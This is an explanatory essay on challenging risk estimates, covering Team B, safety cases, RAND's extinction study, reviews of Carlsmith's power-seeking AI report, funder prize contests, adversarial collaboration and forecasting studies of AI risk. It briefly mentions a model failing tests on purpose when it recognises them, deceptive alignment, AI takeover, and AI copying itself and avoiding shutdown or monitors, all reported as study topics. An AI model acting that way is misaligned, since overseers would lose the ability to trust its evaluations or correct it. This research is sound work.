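| Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | It had 235 |
| It would field a mobile defence against ballistic missiles | It did not |
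| It might upgrade SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | It upgraded none |
| Its military build-up would continue at a growing pace, without economic limits | Its leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and did not raise it for nine years |
| It might be strong enough within ten years to challenge the West directly | By then Mikhail Gorbachev was leading a weakening country and proposing radical disarmament |

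Garthoff had worked on CIA estimates and later helped negotiate arms control with Moscow, so he had his own reasons to dislike Team B. Unlike the number of bombers, his verdict on Soviet intentions depends partly on judgment.

A reader at the time could have caught one of Team B's mistakes, because it was an error in reasoning. The agencies had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without sound, and Team B considered this ominous. Finding such a programme would also have been alarming, but finding one and finding none can't both be evidence of the same danger.

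Team B's complaint that older estimates were too low was fairer. In 1966, the agencies had expected the Soviet Union to have 800 to 1,200 intercontinental missiles by mid-1976, and it ended up with about 1,600. But by the time Team B was pushing the estimates up, they were already too high. According to Garthoff, every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces.

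The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. It found the two technical groups more useful, because they and the agencies learned from each other. It also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents. The committee said newspapers were wrong to report that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate.

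Two senators defended Team B in separate statements. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that anyone investigating why past estimates had misled would naturally pick people who disagreed with those estimates, and that critics would call any panel biased if they disliked its findings. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had tried to judge the quality of two assessments without asking which was correct. Both arguments are reasonable, but Team B did badly by the standard Moynihan proposed, which was how well each side predicted and explained events.

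Replacing one commitment with its opposite is a poor remedy. Suppose an official estimate is 20 points off and is equally likely to be too high or too low. Challengers who always raise it by 20 points will correct it half the time and leave it 40 points too high the other half. The average error is still 20 points, and the worst error has doubled. An AI company that suspects its reports are too reassuring would have the same problem if it recruited only pessimists to challenge them. The Senate committee recommended that outsiders continue to criticise estimates, but in groups that represented a broad range of views.

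### Safety cases and their defeaters

Unlike Team B, which had to argue that a danger was greater than officials thought, someone writing a safety case has to argue that a danger is acceptably small. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on something people can check, such as a test result. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and some AI researchers want developers to write them too.

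Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that requiring people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, because they will look for evidence that it is. She would rather engineers look for ways it could cause an accident.

In September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. He recommended renaming such documents "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what might go wrong.

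Defenders of safety cases reply that authors can build the search for faults into the argument. Under each claim they list its defeaters, meaning reasons it might fail, and either answer each one or admit that they can't. Suppose a company claims that its model can't carry out sabotage, because it failed in hundreds of trials. A defeater might attack:

- **The claim:** another laboratory got the same model to succeed with better tools.
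- **The evidence:** a bug in the scoring program recorded successes as failures.
- **The link between them:** the model recognised the trials as tests and failed on purpose.

Writing down defeaters is one way to consider the opposite, so the experiments by Lord and colleagues offer some indirect support for it. The list also shows readers which objections the author thought of. But an author who wants a reassuring conclusion can list weak objections and leave out a strong one, which is a good reason to have somebody else write the list.

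Answering every defeater doesn't establish the conclusion. If a case depends on ten independent answers and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A mistake in one answer leaves a gap in the argument for safety, though it needn't lead to a disaster.

### RAND's attempt to prove itself wrong

Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, doubted that AI could wipe out humanity and tried to prove themselves wrong. Michael Vermeer, who led the project and worked with an engineer and a mathematician, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", then looked for one. They asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

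The team examined three ways an AI might cause human extinction. It concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon in the world. A pandemic was a plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and an AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The third way was to heat the planet with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. The team calculated that a few hundred megatons of these gases could make the Earth uninhabitable.

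In its May 2025 report, the team called this last route "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" (quoted in The Sociable) but said it was unclear what part AI would play. Vermeer wrote that it was "not absurd" to say that AI could one day kill everyone. That concession is more credible from a team of sceptics than it would be from a campaign group.

The test would have been stronger if the team had defined "conclusively" beforehand. Without a definition, the team could find two routes that might work and still say that neither conclusively refuted the hypothesis. It also considered only three familiar dangers. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI which had already taken control would be in no hurry and could order some people to kill others. The Observatory campaigns on this danger, and its argument assumes that an AI could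 take control, which many sceptics dispute. But RAND had asked what an AI could do, not what was likely, so the scenario deserved an answer.

Vermeer also argued against shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits. A study of whether humans could survive three kinds of disaster can't settle whether development should stop. It also can't give a probability of extinction, because it left out whether an AI would try to cause it.

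### Thirteen estimates of one danger

Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, invited outside criticism of an assessment that found substantial risk. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, one of its analysts, wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided the risk into six steps, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities to estimate a risk of about 5% by 2070. Open Philanthropy asked people with very different views to review the draft and give their own figures, and published 12 of the reviews.

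Open Philanthropy says it later paid for more reviews of the report under a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment, which recruited 21 superforecasters. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with the superforecasters' and with those of two reviewers near opposite ends of the range: Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, and the philosopher David Thorstad.

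| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Some of it seeks power and does great damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
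| It takes power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| **Product of the six** | **5%** | **44%** | **0.00002%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall estimate given** | **5%** | **65%** | **0.00002%** | **1%** |

The 12 reviewers' overall estimates ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of MIRI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned but called its 5% estimate "much too low". The median was just under 3%, fairly close to Carlsmith's figure. This is weak support for his estimate, because Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers and a different selection could have produced a very different median.

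The reviews are more useful for locating the disagreements. Carlsmith's overall estimate is about 230,000 times Thorstad's. The third and fifth steps account for a factor of 32,000 of that difference. On the first step, which concerns how soon advanced AI will arrive, Thorstad gave a higher figure than Carlsmith, so discussing that question would do little to bring their estimates closer together.

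The last two rows also expose a problem with the method. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was well above the product of his own figures, and he worried that splitting a danger into many steps makes it look too small. Soares shared the worry and thought that people should have to list what must go right for humanity to survive. (The superforecasters' mismatch is less telling, since multiplying several medians needn't give the median of the totals.)

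The reviews don't seem to have moved Carlsmith towards the sceptics. According to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of his report, he raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later. After the superforecasters gave a median estimate of 1%, he wrote that he had updated somewhat, but not heavily. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions. He also thought their doubts about the last step were partly about ethics.

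He accepted that the superforecasters' low figures had to reduce his estimate at least a little. The size of the reduction depended on what he had expected them to say, and he admitted that he hadn't written down a forecast. He thought he would have expected low figures, which would make a small change reasonable, but neither he nor his readers can now check what he would have expected.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

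In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered to pay anyone who could change its mind about AI. Its head, Nick Beckstead, published his own probabilities and the changes that would earn a prize. If artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that could replace human workers in any job) arrived by 2070, he thought there was a 15% chance that loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe. An argument that moved this figure to 7% or 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. He offered similar prizes for changing his forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

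This was an advance commitment of a kind that most risk assessments never include. However, one of the two largest prizes for changing the 15% figure was easier to win than the other. An argument must divide the odds by about 6 to move someone from 15% to 3%, but multiply them by 17 to move the same person to 75%. Entrants who thought the danger was overstated therefore needed a weaker argument to win the same money.

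The Fund would also judge the entries itself. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars in this area would admit it had been a mistake, so he arranged for a panel of superforecasters to independently review some entries. If they thought the Fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, the entrant could receive at least $200,000. But FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed. Beckstead, who had left by then, wrote that the Fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes.

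Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023. Under the published rules, two thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it might be. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reported 135 entries and six winners, who shared $225,000. Several winners argued that the danger was smaller or further away than the foundation believed. One put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its makers' aims, below 1% by default.

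Readers asked whether this had changed the foundation's own estimates. In a comment under *Announcing the Winners*, Schukraft replied that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He said it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the foundation, because it had been looking for the best challenges to its views. Another reader was upset because they took the choice of winners as a sign that the foundation was becoming less worried just as the problem became urgent.

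The effect may have been small because the judges already knew the best arguments, or because the essays were not good enough. A small effect is also what one would expect from judges who had built careers on the view under attack. The foundation could have made these explanations easier to tell apart by asking each judge for a probability before and after each essay and publishing the figures with the judge's reasons.

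## Adversarial collaboration, its rules and its record

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree carry out a study together and agree on its methods and tests before anyone knows the results. In Open Philanthropy's contest, by contrast, the people whose views were challenged also judged the challengers. Most scientists who have finished an adversarial collaboration say it was better research than their usual work. Few say it proved them wrong, and there is little evidence on whether it made their beliefs more accurate.

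### How it differs from debate, mediation and peer review

In a debate, each side chooses its own evidence and tries to win over an audience. Academic journals publish a slow version, in which one researcher critiques another's work, the other replies and the critic answers the reply. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came to hate these exchanges. He complained that "hardly anyone ever admits an error" in them, according to American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals*.

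Adversarial collaborators have to agree on a test in advance, though they may still disagree after it. A mediator, by contrast, looks for terms that both sides will accept, and can succeed without anyone learning who was right.

Peer reviewers usually see a study after it is finished, and they don't have to predict anything. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey had the same limitation. If the two organisations had written the survey together, METR could have objected to the "<50% chance" option before any of the 16 staff saw it.

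### The working rules

Kahneman coined the name, but others had used the method before him. In 1988 Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke reported four experiments on whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. Erez had found that they do, while Latham had found that it makes little difference. Each systematically reviewed the other's studies, according to SIOP's *It was science at its best*, and the two designed the experiments together, with Locke as mediator. In 2001 Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented the approach as new in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*. After Locke corrected them, they admitted in an *Erratum* that the method, "though good, is not new".

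Their paper includes a protocol. *In bed with the enemy*, by the psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, promotes adversarial collaboration as an alternative to critique and reply. Clark and Tetlock add the first rule below.

1. Each side describes the other's position until the other accepts the description as fair.
2. The two sides design a study that could count against either of them.
3. Each side says which results would change its mind, at least somewhat, and how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect. A neutral arbiter writes this down.
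4. The arbiter controls the data and settles disputes. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other.
5. Both sides accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more.
6. They publish together by an agreed deadline, with separate discussions if they still disagree.

Preregistration also fixes a plan in advance, but a researcher can write that plan alone. In an adversarial collaboration, an opponent has to accept the plan, which makes it harder for researchers to choose a test that their own view will easily pass.

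Mellers and her colleagues tried the method on a famous puzzle by Kahneman and Amos Tversky about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that some people had misread "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, much as "friends and colleagues" on a guest list means both sets. He predicted that the error would vanish if "and" was changed to "and are". Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

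Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Separate groups of students each estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. A clearly higher estimate for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers would show the error.

| Experiment | Bank tellers | Feminist bank tellers, worded "and" | Feminist bank tellers, worded "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint design, with one other job to estimate | 25 | 40 | 40 |
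| 2. Hertwig's proposal, with nothing else to estimate | 21 | 30 | 22 |
| 3. Kahneman's proposal, with five other categories to rank and estimate | 14 | 26 | 23 |

Kahneman's prediction about Linda held in the first experiment, but the error did not appear with a second character, James. Each man's follow-up experiment then supported his own view. Neither had expected the other items on the form to matter so much. Both now agreed that people make the error more readily when they have something to compare, but they still disagreed about why.

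Mellers and colleagues counted this as a success because they judged a collaboration by the surprises and new hypotheses it produced. By that standard, a project can succeed without making anyone's beliefs more accurate. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). They found the error for Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation, but again no error for James. The replication catalogue FORRT therefore lists the 2001 paper's replication outcome as mixed.

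### Income and happiness

Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported in 2010, from more than 450,000 survey responses, that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income but levelled off at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that average happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000. He had used a phone app to ask 33,391 working adults how they felt at random moments.

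Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, sought an explanation for both results, with Mellers again as the neutral party. They guessed that happiness plateaued only for an unhappy minority, and tested this in Killingsworth's data. Among people near the 15th percentile of happiness, the same percentage rise in income was associated with less than a fifth as much added happiness above $100,000 as below it, and even that small increase could be due to chance. At the 30th percentile, happiness rose about as fast above $100,000 as below it, and at the 85th it rose faster above $100,000.

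The explanation lay in the 2010 questions, which were about whether people had felt happy, sad or worried during much of the previous day. Most well-off people gave the positive answer every time, so the results could separate unhappy people from the rest, but not contented people from delighted ones. Killingsworth and his co-authors compare this to a memory test that nearly all healthy pensioners pass, which detects dementia but can't show who has the best memory. Kahneman accepted that he had in effect measured unhappiness, and Killingsworth accepted that he had missed the plateau because he had looked only at averages.

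Both sides of a public dispute rarely admit specific mistakes, but this dispute was unusually easy to resolve. Both men accepted each other's results as valid and agreed that Killingsworth's measure was the better one. They collected no new data, and Killingsworth analysed his own, whereas the 2001 protocol would have kept the analysis under the arbiter's control. Deaton took no part, and a note on the paper warns readers not to assume that he endorses it. Killingsworth and colleagues also say they were lucky to find such a close match between the two studies.

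### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger project followed the rules more closely and ended with less agreement. It tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and others, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi and others, identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole. Its supporters think this network is mainly at the back of the brain.

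*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an adversarial collaboration. Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to register predictions, with criteria for passing and failing. Neutral teams recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each.

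Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when an image appeared and another when it vanished. In the main analysis, none of the 655 electrodes in epilepsy patients' prefrontal cortices showed both bursts. The method could evidently detect such a pattern, because it found one at ten electrodes elsewhere.

Integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the image was on screen. The results supported this, although only 25 of 657 electrodes there showed the pattern. The theory also predicted that visual areas would stay synchronised throughout, but they didn't.

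Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. Supporters of integrated information theory blamed the missing synchrony partly on poor coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. These supporters had approved the general method in advance, but surgeons place the electrodes where patients need them, so nobody could have promised better coverage.

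The theories could also survive failed predictions. The experiment tested their claims about where and when the brain produces consciousness, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could revise those claims and keep the mathematical or computational core.

After the team announced its results in 2023, a group of 124 experts signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and saying the experiment hadn't tested the theory's fundamental claims. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter had "much fervor and little fact", according to The New York Times (2025). Hakwan Lau, who helped write the letter and has a rival theory, saw no sign that the results had affected either theory. The neuroscientist Anil Seth was more impressed, but thought the most one could hope for was that "other people may change their minds". *Protocol for testing global neuronal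 workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

### A dispute that narrowed

A smaller dispute ended in closer agreement. People who glance at a display of faces tend to overestimate how many belong to an ethnic minority. Two camps disagreed about whether they overestimate more when that group is also a minority where they live. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how language models organised the competing claims and drafted experiments, which the researchers turned into two preregistered studies. People did overestimate more when the group was a minority where they lived, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

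The researchers didn't compare this approach with a collaboration without AI, so it is unclear how much the models helped. They suggest that an AI tool can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. But in a dispute about AI risk, people who distrust a company would have good reason to doubt that its model is neutral.

### Better tests, but few changed minds

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars from 13 projects about their experience. Most thought the work was better than their other research, and nobody thought it was worse. Arbiters said they could see the choices each team would have made alone, which would have led to confident and contradictory results. These answers support the claim that opponents design better tests together, but they are participants' opinions of their own work.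 Clark and Tetlock also promote the method, so they have a stake in the findings.

The cases support a second benefit more directly, which is that collaborators find out what they disagree about. This is useful even if nobody changes sides. Killingsworth and Kahneman traced their dispute to the difference between happy and unhappy people, and Hertwig and Kahneman traced much of theirs to the other items on a form.

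The evidence that people change their minds is weaker. Kahneman, who named the method, said in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* that "people don't change their minds." Of the scholars surveyed, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and the rest said it was complicated. None said that the results favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. If every dispute had a winner and both sides judged the results fairly, about as many people would report losing as winning. The winners may have been keener to answer the survey, or motivated reasoning may have persisted despite the collaboration.

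Some adversarial collaborations produce results that leave less room for interpretation. Gideon Nave and his colleagues found in 2017 that extra testosterone made men rely more on intuition, but later studies conflicted with that finding. The rival teams then tested 1,000 men together and did not replicate the original result, according to PsyPost's *Contrary to popular belief, a testosterone boost doesn't make men overconfident*.

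There is hardly any evidence on whether participants end up with more accurate beliefs, since people can change their minds without becoming more accurate. Researchers could test accuracy by asking each side to forecast the result of a later replication, before and after the collaboration, and comparing the errors. Isch and colleagues didn't measure beliefs directly, and they recommend that future surveys question people before and after. *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), on the blog Replication Index, concludes from the few existing projects that they "do not overcome human biases".

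Even these results probably overstate how well the method works, because failed collaborations often leave no paper. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people from 18 projects. They knew of one project that had broken down, whose members then published separately, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Suppose 100 people start collaborations, 40 finish, and 34% of those who finish change their minds. If none of the 60 who dropped out changed theirs, the rate among everyone who started is about 14%.

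### Would it work on AI risk?

In the happiness dispute, both sides accepted the same measure, could run a test that might prove either of them wrong, and were willing to take part. The case for using adversarial collaboration on catastrophic AI risk depends on whether the dispute over that risk has the same advantages.

Everyone would recognise human extinction as a catastrophe, but people disagree about which lesser outcomes count. Carlsmith and the superforecasters, for example, disagreed about whether an AI takeover does. Opponents can more easily agree on a narrow measure, such as how often in 300 copied tasks a model does something harmful and conceals it.

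No one can test the main question soon, or would want to. A narrower test is possible, but it may bear only slightly on the larger dispute. Researchers on another consciousness project warn in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* that looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises about peripheral matters. People who disagree about AI may likewise find it easiest to agree on a test when the result would matter little to either side.

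Even an important test could leave most of a disagreement unresolved. Carlsmith and Thorstad differed most over how hard it is to make AI safe. If they agreed completely on that question after a joint study but changed no other estimates, Carlsmith's estimate of the danger would still be nearly 600 times Thorstad's.

A test also has to finish while its result still matters. The consciousness project took seven years from its first meeting to publication, according to the Cogitate Consortium's history of the project, while AI developers replace their leading models within months. To keep up, opponents could agree once on a test and how to interpret its results, then apply it to each new model. They would have to keep the tasks secret and replace any that a model might have seen in training.

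Willing participants may be hardest to find where adversarial collaboration would be most useful. Clark, Isch and colleagues argue in *Assume a can opener* that collaboration between rival camps is especially important when a debate is politically charged and has high policy stakes. But those stakes also give people more to lose. A developer would have to let an arbiter control the results and publish them even if the company withdrew. A campaign group would have to name a result that would lower its risk estimate, and then tell its donors if that result occurred.

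Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting people who share a view but haven't built their careers on it. Such people would be easier to find and could design a fair test, but their concessions wouldn't bind Anthropic or MIRI. The result could still help officials and other readers who hadn't taken a side, which is all Seth hoped for from the consciousness experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, has persuaded AI sceptics and worried experts to examine their disagreement together, so some committed people are willing to take part.

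## What happened when AI sceptics and worried experts worked together

The institute has brought the two sides together twice. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. In 2023 it asked 11 AI sceptics and 11 worried experts to spend eight weeks looking for evidence that would change their minds. By the end of the second project, each side could state the other's case, but their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 still differed by a factor of more than 100. The two sides were much closer on whether AI would eventually do great harm.

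### The 2022 tournament

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, which is difficult when the event is decades away. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) noted that forecasters of such events get feedback slowly and have few good short-term stand-ins for the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore also rewarded persuasion in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) went through four stages of discussion, with an incentive to predict accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

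Experts gave higher chances of extinction than superforecasters did for every danger, and the difference was largest for AI. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of human extinction from AI at 3%. The median superforecaster's figures were 2.13% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views through discussion.

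Critics had offered explanations for the gap, some of which appear in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never heard the arguments about extinction from AI, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while answering a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If they were right, more time with better-informed opponents should have narrowed the gap.

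### Eleven against eleven

Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023. The sceptics they chose had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned side, they chose AI safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. They began with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

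Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for concern and questioned AI risk experts in three sessions. All participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

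| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median estimate began at 250 times the sceptics' and ended at about 170 times. The discussions contributed little to this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public reacted to AI in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one mentioned the project's discussions, which had made a takeover that left some people alive seem more likely. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version of the study, *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*,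 in 2025.

### Putting a value on a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about whether a particular event would happen by 2030. To choose between them, Rosenberg and colleagues needed a measure of how much each answer would matter. An event that would transform someone's view is a poor crux if that person is almost sure it won't happen, so the measure has to include the event's probability.

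They used the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A crux is valuable if learning the answer would improve a person's expected log score on the main question. Let p be someone's current estimate of the risk and q the estimate after learning the answer. The improvement is then:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

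The value of the crux is the average of the two possible improvements, weighted by how likely each answer is:

value = P(yes) × D(risk if yes, p) + P(no) × D(risk if no, p)

The strongest shared crux was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. One concerned participant, whom the researchers call Yael, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and the chance of such a finding at 31.5%. Yael's risk estimate would rise to 30.5% after a yes and fall to 19.4% after a no. With logarithms to base 10:

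- **Yes:** 0.305 × log(0.305/0.229) + 0.695 × log(0.695/0.771) = 0.0066
- **No:** 0.194 × log(0.194/0.229) + 0.806 × log(0.806/0.771) = 0.0016
- **Value:** 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016 = 0.0032

Knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.234 to Yael on the same scale. One of the best cruxes that 22 people could find in two months was therefore worth 1.4% as much to Yael as certainty. It was worth about 1/4,000 as much to Blake, a sceptic, whose estimate would be 0.22% if the crux resolved yes and 0.196% if it resolved no.

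A second measure estimates how much the answer to a crux would reduce the disagreement between two people. Yael and Blake began 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more, while a no would narrow it to about 19. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of a yes and calculated that learning the answer should remove 5.35% of the disagreement on their logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the expected gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7.

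This crux would narrow the disagreement mainly because several years without AI developing the dangerous abilities would reassure the concerned group.

### What would change their minds

The table gives each group's median answers for some of the cruxes. At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
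|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
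| The US economy grows by 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

Of the cruxes that would be resolved by 2030, the most valuable to each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If alignment researchers changed theirs, the concerned group's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's would stay the same. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated their peers' opinions as a sign of what else had happened by 2030. That is a reasonable way to use a trusted source, but it leaves each side waiting for its own members to change their minds first.

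The sceptics were also unlikely to raise their estimates much, because they started so low. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%, because the present estimate has to equal the average of the possible later ones. Careful people with low estimates will therefore look stubborn even when their estimates are well founded.

US economic growth, often discussed as a sign of transformative AI, had no value as a crux for the median member of either group. Members of the same group also disagreed about what faster growth would mean. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a year of 15% growth in the world economy by 2070, ten participants said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as proof that people could control powerful AI, and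 others saw it as proof that powerful AI had arrived.

Most of the cruxes will not resolve until 2030. The one about mathematics would do little to settle the dispute, even though both groups thought AI was unlikely to produce a solution. By their own answers, a solution by AI would put the sceptics at about 0.12% and the concerned group at about 20%. The crux about copying and shutdown is demanding because evaluators must find all three abilities under realistic conditions, so an agent that only evades its monitors would meet just part of the test.

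### Why most of the gap remained

Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and each group's account of the other's arguments largely matched the other's own list. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics mostly reasoned that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Either approach can combine moderate probabilities into an extreme estimate, so the sceptics had missed an argument that accounts for much of the difference between the two groups' estimates.

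Different time horizons explain more of the disagreement. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to deploy some systems.

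The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When AI causes one of the bad outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

These are separate medians, so the columns needn't add up. The groups' estimates differ by a factor of less than five for bad outcomes before 2100, but by a factor of about 170 for existential catastrophe. This is the project's most useful finding for policymakers, since a 7.6% chance of such harm this century would justify expensive precautions. Several sceptics said they considered their own estimates worryingly high.

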